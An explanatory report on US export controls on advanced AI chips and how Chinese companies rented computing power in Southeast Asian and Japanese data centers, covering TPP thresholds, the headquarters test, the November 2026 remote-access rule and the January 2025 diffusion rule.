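# Third-country data centers as a way around US controls on AI chips

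## What US chip controls cover and why renting abroad fell outside them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. For four years these rules governed where the chips could go and who could receive them, but generally not who could pay to use a chip lawfully installed in a data center in, say, Malaysia or Japan. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. This offshore rental stayed largely outside US licensing until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to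 stop companies from circumventing the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

### What the EAR controls

The EAR applies to commodities, software and technology, which it calls "items", and to certain movements of them. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within one foreign country. If none of these happens, an exporter ordinarily doesn't need a license.

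Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, so many reach customers without ever entering the United States. The EAR still covers them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the regulations cover everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign goods with enough US content, and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software. This last provision is called the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced chips that BIS (2023) adopted applied to shipments to listed countries of concern, and to shipments anywhere if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

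"Advanced chips" here means the processors classified under 3A090 in the EAR and the computers containing them, classified under 4A090. Some of these servers fall under other classifications, for example because they also contain encryption, and BIS adds ".z" to those classifications so that the same controls apply.

### Measuring a chip

What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

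TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. The factor of two counts the multiplication and addition separately. Manufacturers' data sheets usually do this already, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. Chips tend to run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which format the manufacturer advertises. If the scores for different formats differ, the highest one counts.

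Nvidia's H100, in its standard server version, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Some marketing figures are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip half the arithmetic; the EAR disregards that shortcut.)

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figure, about 1,979 trillion operations, gives the same TPP. A server with eight H100s therefore has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s in 95 such servers.

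A chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. BIS added the density measure in 2023 because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by combining a larger number of smaller data-center chips. A second category, 3A090.b, covers less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use for large-scale training. Exporters could send those even to China under a license exception if they notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800.

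### Country groups and the headquarters test

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:1 lists countries of national security concern, D:4 lists countries of concern for missile proliferation, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is in all three, and the chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, while Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore are in none of the three. Groups A:5 and A:6 list closer partners. For advanced chips, membership in either cancels the effect of D:1 or D:4, so Israel, which is in D:4, is exempt from the requirement.

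The original rule of October 2022 required licenses to ship data-center chips such as the H100 to China and Macau. Its successor, in force from 17 November 2023, covered more destinations and added a condition about the customer.

| Destination of the chips | Customer with headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Any other customer |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 country or Macau | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
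| D:1 or D:4 country, unless also in A:5 or A:6 | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of approval |
| Anywhere else | License, under the headquarters test | No license |

The headquarters test, in the first cell of the bottom row, was new. It requires a supplier to get a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if it knows they are destined for a company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to check. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) therefore advises exporters and resellers to research the corporate structure of every customer and end user. The test later moved to another section of the EAR, and some exporters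 wondered whether it had lapsed, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it had applied throughout (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

Suppose a company in Singapore, with a parent in Shanghai, orders fifty H100 servers for a hall it leases in Singapore. Under the test, the distributor needs a license because of where the parent is, even though Singapore is outside the groups of concern. If the distributor ships without a license, it breaks US law, even though the servers never enter China.

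Now the same company signs a three-year contract with a Malaysian data-center operator that has no Chinese parent. The operator buys the fifty servers, takes delivery in Malaysia and keeps title to them. Before November 2026 that purchase needed no license in practice, because Malaysia was in none of the groups, the buyer was not a restricted customer, and BIS never enforced the worldwide licensing of the January 2025 diffusion rule. The Singapore company's engineers log in, upload their data, train a model and download the result. The company has used the same fifty servers without receiving a controlled chip.

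When BIS wrote the test, it knew that offshore rental would fall outside it. Among its reasons for acting, BIS cited press reports of Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, and of Chinese companies "accessing and operating" data centers outside China. But it said the new control was aimed at Chinese cloud providers that set up servers abroad. For Chinese cloud customers, BIS only requested comments, asking providers of rented computing what additional rules, including duties to identify customers, might be workable.

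### Why computing power counted as a service

That customer's legal position rested on a letter written long before the chip controls. In October 2008 a company asked how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, then new services that let customers run programs over the internet on a provider's pooled machines. BIS (2009) replied that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

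The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality and was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed and took home. Ordinary export rules still applied to any controlled software the provider sent the user, and to any manuals or technical help that were not publicly available. A US person also still needed a license for any service that the person knew would directly assist work on missiles in a D:4 country, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But those prohibitions depend on what the provider knows, and the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running.

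BIS extended this reasoning in two later letters. The first, which it lists under January 2011 as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dealt with foreign IT staff who can see controlled data on a provider's network. Latham & Watkins explain that the provider needs no export license for this access because it is not the exporter of its users' data. The second, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned programs that customers use on a server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software here either, because the user sends data in and gets processed data back.

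BIS wrote all three letters in response to specific companies' circumstances, and none with AI training in mind. Its interpretation was reasonable in 2009, since a rule that made every sale of computing time a potential export would have been unworkable for providers. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 letter with letting the online software business grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. The interpretation became a problem in 2022, when BIS began to control chips because of what thousands of them can do together. The aim was now to keep computation from Chinese developers, but the regulations still applied only to the hardware.

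Under the accepted reading, the headquarters test did not cover rental. The EAR defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A tenant in a data center uses the chips, perhaps all of them and for years, but does not receive them, and on the 2009 reading the operator has supplied only a service. This distinction was accepted, although it is a fairly thin basis for a billion-dollar contract. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that before November 2026, the 2009 letter and its reaffirmation in 2014 meant that US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

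It is disputed whether BIS lacked the authority to close the gap or chose not to use it. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, argued that the agency "has no authority to require a license" for remote use. The bill, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would add remote access to the underlying statute. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes between domestic and foreign data centers. BIS had few tools for data centers inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export. For foreign data centers, it could have attached conditions to the chips' export licenses but chose not to.

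The record mostly supports Tan on the foreign case. Even the 2009 letter contains a precedent, involving computers that had gone abroad under a license exception. The exception barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using the computers in person or remotely. BIS held that the bar still applied when the owner used them to provide a service outside the EAR, and relaxed it only for pooled systems in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. More recently, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) on chip exports to China and Macau made it a condition that the recipient screen its remote users. License conditions alone would have done little in Malaysia, where most buyers needed no license. But BIS had created the headquarters test in 2023 under its existing powers, and could have written a similar control on supplying data centers that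 serve Chinese tenants. It did so in November 2026, without waiting for the Senate.

### Ownership, rental and smuggling

News reports about Chinese companies "getting" Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia often run together arrangements with very different legal standing.

Until 17 November 2023, Chinese companies could own controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in most of the world. Since then, suppliers have needed a license to ship the chips to such a subsidiary, wherever it is. The control applies when chips are shipped, so those a subsidiary had lawfully received earlier remained legal to keep.

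Offshore rental was lawful on BIS's published reading, and companies used it openly. Tan cites Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for the use of 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which accessed about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation through a data center in Indonesia. In May 2026, Tan called such arrangements "perfectly legal", but the weapons-related prohibitions always applied, and the chips had to have reached the data center lawfully. The legality of past arrangements is also in some doubt, because BIS made assertions in the November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those assertions "significant but contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 letter has a strong argument, though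 perhaps not a complete defense.

Smuggling, the physical movement of controlled chips to a restricted destination or customer without a license, was illegal throughout this period. In a simple case, a reseller declares a Malaysian buyer and then forwards the servers to Shenzhen. A Singapore subsidiary that hides its Chinese parent to take delivery also takes part in smuggling, even if the machines never leave Singapore.

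The same building can hold more than one of these arrangements. If the Chinese tenant owns the Malaysian landlord, the tenant in effect owns the servers too, and the headquarters test applied to every server delivered there after November 2023. If an independent landlord bought its chips from a smuggler, the supply was illegal whatever the terms of the lease. Telling these cases apart requires the purchase records and the name of the landlord's ultimate parent, because a photograph of Chinese engineers working on Nvidia racks in Johor could show any of them.

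## How a Chinese company trains a model in a foreign data center

In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the press has not named, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded their data onto the servers to train a model, and later took the results back to China. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal that June, describes the trip and is the most detailed public account of an offshore rental from the customer's side. Reporters have learned more about the providers in two other deals: ByteDance's leases from Aolani Cloud in Malaysia, and INF Tech's use of servers at the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Most of what is public about all three deals comes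 from the Journal and its unnamed sources, and the companies have confirmed only parts of it.

### Who pays for the servers

INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* traces the chips it uses back to California, where Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a company that builds servers around Nvidia's processors. Aivres then sold Indosat 32 GB200 racks for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after securing INF Tech as a customer, according to PC Gamer's article on a Wall Street Journal investigation that claims to have tracked the chips. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304 at roughly $43,000 each. The chips' reported destination was Jakarta, and INF Tech used them over a network, although PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China".

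None of these sales needed a license. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export. The onward shipment was subject to the EAR, but Indonesia was in none of the country groups of concern. Indosat's controlling shareholder is Ooredoo of Qatar, so the headquarters test did not trigger a license requirement either. The Chinese server maker Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, but a minority stake of that size did not extend the blacklisting to Aivres.

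ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents servers from Aolani Cloud, a much smaller company. Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger plan for about 500 Blackwell systems, with 36,000 B200 chips in all and hardware probably costing more than $2.5 billion.

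Aolani told the newspaper that it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. The new cluster would multiply that by 25, and the Tom's Hardware article *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* noted that it was unclear who was funding it. Banks were apparently going to provide some of the money. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a $480 million loan to Aolani, with the Singapore bank DBS as lead arranger. Even if Aolani had meant all of it for the Blackwell cluster, the loan would have covered less than a fifth of the cost. The rest could come from shareholders, supplier credit or advance payments from ByteDance. Advance payments alone would not make ByteDance the owner, but the more of the hardware a tenant funds, the harder it is to tell its lease from a purchase.

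Private investors also finance servers. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, invested $5 million in a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund's manager first secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and placed them in a Malaysian data center. Ooi told Huang and Lin that the pitch had been to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

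The building and the servers inside it often belong to different companies with separate debts. The building's owner supplies the hall, electricity and cooling. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다* (황, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, explains that developers sign long leases with large tenants and borrow against the expected rent. DayOne, a Singapore developer, secured about $3.67 billion of additional financing in October 2026 to expand in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A single customer, which Reuters presumed was ByteDance, provided 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of that year.

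Banks needed no export license to make these loans. The EAR forbids financing a shipment known to break the rules, but before November 2026 a delivery to an independent Malaysian operator generally didn't break them. Lenders who asked to see the leases probably knew more about the Chinese tenants than BIS did. Nvidia knew its direct buyer, and the server builder knew the operator. Customs officials saw only the goods. Taiwan's trade figures, which don't identify who would use the hardware remotely, show that $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors went to Malaysia in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024.

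### What the tenant signs

The operator owns the servers. Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them, and Nvidia's spokesman said the export rules "by design" let companies build and run clouds outside controlled countries. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, but their statements were correct under BIS's published interpretation of the rules.

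None of the parties has published a contract. A lease for training has to reserve particular machines, because a job spread over hundreds of servers stops or slows when another customer takes some of them. It also has to cover the fast network between the servers and enough storage for the data. Tan writes that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Such a contract can run for most of a chip's useful life, so the tenant gets nearly everything an owner has except the right to move or sell the machines.

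Before November 2026, signing such a lease did not require a US license, and the operator did not have to file it with BIS. Nvidia and its resellers asked more questions, because they had to be sure the operator was not a front for a restricted customer.

The company in the hard-drive case had first used the same Malaysian data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data center asked the company to sign through a Malaysian entity instead. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. The company registered an entity in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The entity's entry in the public corporate registry did not show that the business behind it was Chinese.

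A company might disguise a legal lease because a supplier who finds a Chinese tenant may wonder who really owns the servers, and can refuse the operator's next order without proof. The tenant may also have expected the law to change. The disguise is not evidence of smuggling, because Huang and Lin describe a rental, not a purchase.

### Suitcases or cables

The engineers told colleagues that sending their data over the internet could take months, and that flying would be faster. Whether they were right depends on how much data they had, and the published figures differ by a factor of 60. Huang and Lin wrote that the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took this to mean 80 terabytes on each drive, or 4,800 terabytes in total.

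The lower figure is almost certainly correct. It works out to about 1.3 terabytes for each of the 60 drives, which is an ordinary size. The higher figure would require 80 terabytes per drive, more than double the capacity of the largest hard disks that manufacturers had announced by early 2025.

A byte has eight bits, so the transfer time is:

time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ line speed in bits per second

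Sending 80 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second line takes (80 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 640,000 seconds, a little over a week. The times in the table are based on the assumption that the line runs at full speed throughout. The last row uses 500 gigabytes as an example of the "several hundred gigabytes" that the engineers brought home.

| Data | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
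| 80 terabytes (the likely load) | 7.4 days | 17.8 hours |
| 4.8 petabytes (the higher reading) | 444 days | 44 days |
| 500 gigabytes (the return trip) | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |

A direct flight from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur takes six to seven hours. If the whole trip took a day door to door, the four suitcases moved data at about 7.4 gigabits per second. Copying adds roughly two hours per drive at each end, though a technician can copy many drives at once. Flying the drives over is therefore most of a week faster than using a 1-gigabit line and slightly slower than using a 10-gigabit line.

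That is much shorter than the "months" the engineers estimated. Sending 80 terabytes in two months takes only about 120 megabits per second, so their usable connection out of China must have been slower than that, or they had another reason to fly. A slow connection is plausible, since fast private lines across the Chinese border are expensive. But the team had already spent more than eight weeks preparing the data, so another week for the transfer would hardly have mattered. The engineers may also have wanted to be discreet. On the previous year's trip they had packed all the drives into one piece of luggage, but this time they split them among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

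The EAR did not cover this step, because a Chinese company's own spreadsheets and videos are not US items. Chinese data law did apply, and customs officers in both countries could have seen the drives. Malaysia had little to enforce. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), its trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. The ministry also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions. It added that circumventing export controls was illegal, but did not say whether renting servers counted as circumvention.

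### Training the model and taking it home

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them. The software divides the training data among the chips. Each chip calculates how the weights should change to slightly improve the model's predictions on its share, and the chips combine their results over the network inside the building. This cycle repeats for weeks or months. The software regularly saves a copy of the weights so that training can resume from the last copy if a server breaks.

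Engineers can supervise all of this from China because commands and progress charts need very little bandwidth. Fixing a mistake in the data is harder. The team in the hard-drive case adjusted its training program before departure because it knew major changes would be difficult once the data was abroad.

US licensing rules did not cover what the tenant computed, apart from the weapons-related prohibitions. In May 2025, two months after the engineers' flight, the Commerce Department issued guidance warning US companies to take steps against customers using American chips to train Chinese models. The guidance did not require a license for rentals in general.

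The operator was the outsider best placed to see the training. It could tell from power and network readings that a large job was running, and could in principle have inspected more. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and Tan suspects that this is why Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries. This is plausible, but Tan offers no direct evidence for it.

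The trained model is small compared with what went into training it. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a single portable drive. The engineers brought home several hundred gigabytes, including the model's weights. No US export control in force required a license for this, and an observer would have had trouble telling the file from any other large download. A government that wants to stop an offshore training run therefore has to act earlier, when the chips are delivered or the tenant signs the lease.

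The number of important Chinese models trained this way is uncertain. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models, Qwen and Doubao respectively, in Southeast Asia on chips leased from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Both models were near the top of international rankings at the time. Operators in Singapore said that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* describes the training as offshore "at least in part", which could mean the main run or only preliminary experiments. Tan goes further and writes that the two companies seem to have relied primarily on Southeast Asian chips for their most advanced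 models. The public evidence better supports the weaker claim, since it includes no chip counts for any particular model.

Tan also doubts that a deal like INF Tech's matters much by itself, arguing that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too dismissive, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which are considerably slower. INF Tech could train a capable model from scratch on 2,300 Blackwells, though this would not put it among the leading developers, which have since moved to much larger clusters.

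### Resellers, affiliates and a tenant's own racks

The planned Aolani cluster is an example of dedicated capacity, in which an operator installs machines largely for one customer, who can use them as if it owned them. This arrangement suits long training runs, but it is conspicuous. Aolani's suppliers and bankers almost certainly knew who wanted the 36,000 chips.

A smaller customer can rent servers from a reseller, which leases them from an operator and sublets them for months or weeks. A company can also take over an existing lease, as a Beijing technology company did in early 2025 with 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had earmarked for an American cloud company. Even if Nvidia had thoroughly vetted the first tenant, it might have known nothing about the second. Before November 2026, US law treated a sublease like any other rental, but each additional company between the chip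 maker and the user made the user harder to identify.

The customer named in the contract may also be a local affiliate. The headquarters test treated affiliates the same whether they were little more than a registry entry, like the one in Kuala Lumpur, or working businesses. ByteDance, for example, has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

Asia Times mentions that Chinese companies could also install their own server cabinets in a Southeast Asian data center. The tenant then rents only space and power, so the headquarters test applied to the chips in the cabinets. Industry sources tend to mention this arrangement together with buying computing power, though only the cabinet arrangement needed a license.

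### Training a model and serving its users

After training a model, a company also needs chips to answer users' requests, which is called inference. A training run is one long job that can take place anywhere with enough chips and electricity, while inference consists of millions of short jobs that should run near users to reduce delays.

Chinese companies tend to split the work between countries. Alibaba and ByteDance can train a model abroad on Nvidia chips, then bring the weights home and serve Chinese users on processors from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. They have good reason to keep the model abroad for users elsewhere. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, and its AI products include the chatbot Dola and the video generator Dreamina. It planned to use the Aolani cluster for research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers around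 the world.

The count of 36,000 chips therefore does not show how much training ByteDance does offshore. The company could use most of them for training one month and for inference the next, and an outsider could not tell which without the operator's records. The distinction did not matter under US law before November 2026, but it now matters somewhat. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both training and running advanced models, but exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to pick what to show each user.

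### What limits the route

Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, told Asia Times that "you can export your data to train your model", then import it back. Chinese law makes this much harder for some data. A company must pass a government security assessment before it exports data that regulators class as important, or personal information on more than a million people in a year. Tom's Hardware overstates these rules in its article on Alibaba and ByteDance, which reports that private data cannot leave China, so companies must do any further training on Chinese users' data at home, even if they built the base model abroad. Text and images from the public internet, which make up most of what a base model learns from, pose less of a problem. The restriction is a bigger obstacle later, when a company wants to improve its product with records of how Chinese customers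 use it.

Cost is a weaker constraint. The planned Aolani cluster would cost $2.5 billion for 36,000 chips, or about $69,000 per chip. Over five years of uninterrupted use, that is $1.60 per chip per hour, before electricity, the building, interest and the operator's profit. A Chinese company that could buy the chips legally would have to pay for most of this at home too. Renting adds the intermediaries' margins, the engineers' travel and weeks of preparation. Huang and Lin found that people in the industry were turning to rental partly because smuggling had become harder, which suggests they considered the extra expense bearable.

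Distance is a minor obstacle to using a data center remotely. Beijing and Kuala Lumpur are roughly 4,400 kilometres apart, and light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal needs at least 44 milliseconds for the round trip, and longer in practice because real cables take detours. An engineer typing commands barely notices such a delay, and a chatbot user in Beijing could tolerate it. But if a single training run were split between the two cities, the chips would spend much of their time waiting, because they exchange results continually. This is one reason to send the data to the foreign data center and do the whole run there.

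The most serious weakness of this arrangement is that the Chinese company doesn't own the machines. It can plan for seven years, but its provider depends on Nvidia for new chips and on banks for credit, and both are exposed to US policy. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this demand as a scramble for the providers. A provider that relied on ByteDance as heavily as DayOne apparently does would fall well short of 51%.

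On 12 November, three people familiar with the matter described a rush by Chinese companies to rent capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The companies feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would prompt Washington to restrict remote use. The new rule took effect a week later. Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies on a large scale had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they wished to continue.

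Suppliers and lenders reacted before that deadline. On 28 November, an industry insider told Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that Nvidia had notified partners including Dell and Supermicro of a temporary halt to server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026). By then, Aolani's $480 million loan was already frozen, and five lenders were discussing whether to pull out. ByteDance could still use the servers Aolani already had, but it could no longer count on the 36,000 chips.

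## Country tiers, caps and approved data centers under the January 2025 diffusion rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have limited how many advanced chips Malaysia could import. It came out on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office and almost two years before lenders froze Aolani's loan. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but they never had to, because in May BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

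BIS had based its earlier chip controls on the judgment that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. The diffusion rule instead focused on the very large clusters needed to train the most advanced models. BIS wanted some control over where anyone built one, including companies with no connection to China.

### Three tiers of countries

The rule required a license to send chips in the stricter category, 3A090.a, or servers containing them, to any country. It exempted most buyers in friendly countries and set quotas for most others. BIS didn't number these groups of countries, but lawyers and journalists soon called them tiers.

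| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners | No license for companies based there, if they signed a certification |
| 2 | About 150 others, including Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India | License for all but small orders; approval likely up to a cap |
| 3 | About two dozen: Country Group D:5 and Macau | License, presumption of denial, as before |

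The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries plus Macau in tier 3. The law firm seems to have missed Myanmar, which is also under a US arms embargo and would bring the total to 24.

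Tier 2 included all the main host countries for offshore rental of AI chips except Japan. Independent operators in Malaysia, Singapore and India now needed a license for the first time. Those in the UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed one, and the main change for them was a published quota in place of case-by-case decisions.

BIS also extended the headquarters test to friendly countries. A company could use the tier 1 exemption only if both it and its ultimate parent were based in tier 1. A Malaysian company building a data center in Germany would therefore have needed a license, although BIS would normally have granted it.

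### Small orders and country caps

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so the number of chips allowed under each limit depends on the chip model. The table uses 15,800 TPP for an H100 and 36,000 for the newer B200.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
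| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |

BIS clearly based the limits on the H100, since each works out to a round number of H100s. But Nvidia was already shipping Blackwell chips by early 2025, and a buyer would have reached each limit with fewer than half as many of those.

The small-order exception let a company in a tier 2 country receive chips without a license, and these chips did not count toward the country's cap. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under this exception, particularly those from universities and hospitals. The buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit, and the exporter had to ship to it directly, not through a distributor. Subsidiaries of one parent shared a single allowance, but unrelated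 companies each had their own, so thirty of them in one country could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's cap.

The rule also apparently contained a drafting error. The exception's own text excludes only tier 3 countries and companies based in them, but the exception is missing from another provision's list of those that exporters could use for D:1 and D:4 countries. Read literally, the rule barred small orders to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

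Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, and then follow a policy of denial. The cap covered all three years together, and chips delivered before 2025 did not count. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100% by giving the United States assurances about protecting the technology. To stop companies from hoarding quota, BIS required a purchase order with each application and limited licenses to one year instead of the usual four.

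Two deals from the previous section show how tight these limits were. Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s come to about 1.3 billion TPP, well over Malaysia's basic three-year cap. Indosat's 2,304 chips, at about 40,000 TPP each, come to 92 million TPP, more than three times the small-order limit. They would have used 12% of Indonesia's cap on a single tenant.

The rule is unclear about whether the country cap applies to an American company building a data center in Malaysia, a tier 2 country, on an ordinary license. One provision gives companies based in tier 1 countries a presumption of approval with no stated limit, while another applies the cap to shipments to any tier 2 destination. The large American cloud companies probably would not have had to test this, because BIS had designed a separate route for them.

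### From one approval scheme to two

That route grew out of a scheme that BIS announced on 30 September 2024. A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without getting a license for each shipment. The program already covered certain companies in China and India, such as AMD's Chinese subsidiaries. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) extended it to data centers.

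Under its original terms (Federal Register, 2024), the scheme covered data centers in countries where advanced chips already needed a license, except countries in group D:5. It was therefore useful in the Gulf but irrelevant in Malaysia. BIS expected only about ten applications.

Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, and their government had to give Washington assurances about the technology. Approved operators then had to report twice a year on who their customers were and how each was using the chips. One of the conditions BIS said it might impose was a commitment not to provide computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". More than two years before the November 2026 rule, BIS was therefore prepared to limit offshore rental as a condition of supplying chips, though only for operators that applied to the scheme.

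In January 2025 BIS split the scheme in two. The universal authorization was for companies based in tier 1, such as Microsoft or a large Japanese operator. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside tier 3, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. In exchange, the company had to keep most of its chips at home or in friendly countries:

- No more than 25% of its total AI computing power could be outside tier 1.
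- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside tier 1.
- A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 250,000 in tier 2, with up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. Those 70,000 would have exceeded Malaysia's basic cap, but none would have counted toward it. The percentages favored companies that were already very large, since an operator with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia.

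The national authorization was open to companies based anywhere outside tier 3. It covered one country at a time, and the limit was a fixed quantity that rose each quarter:

| Period | TPP per company, per country | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
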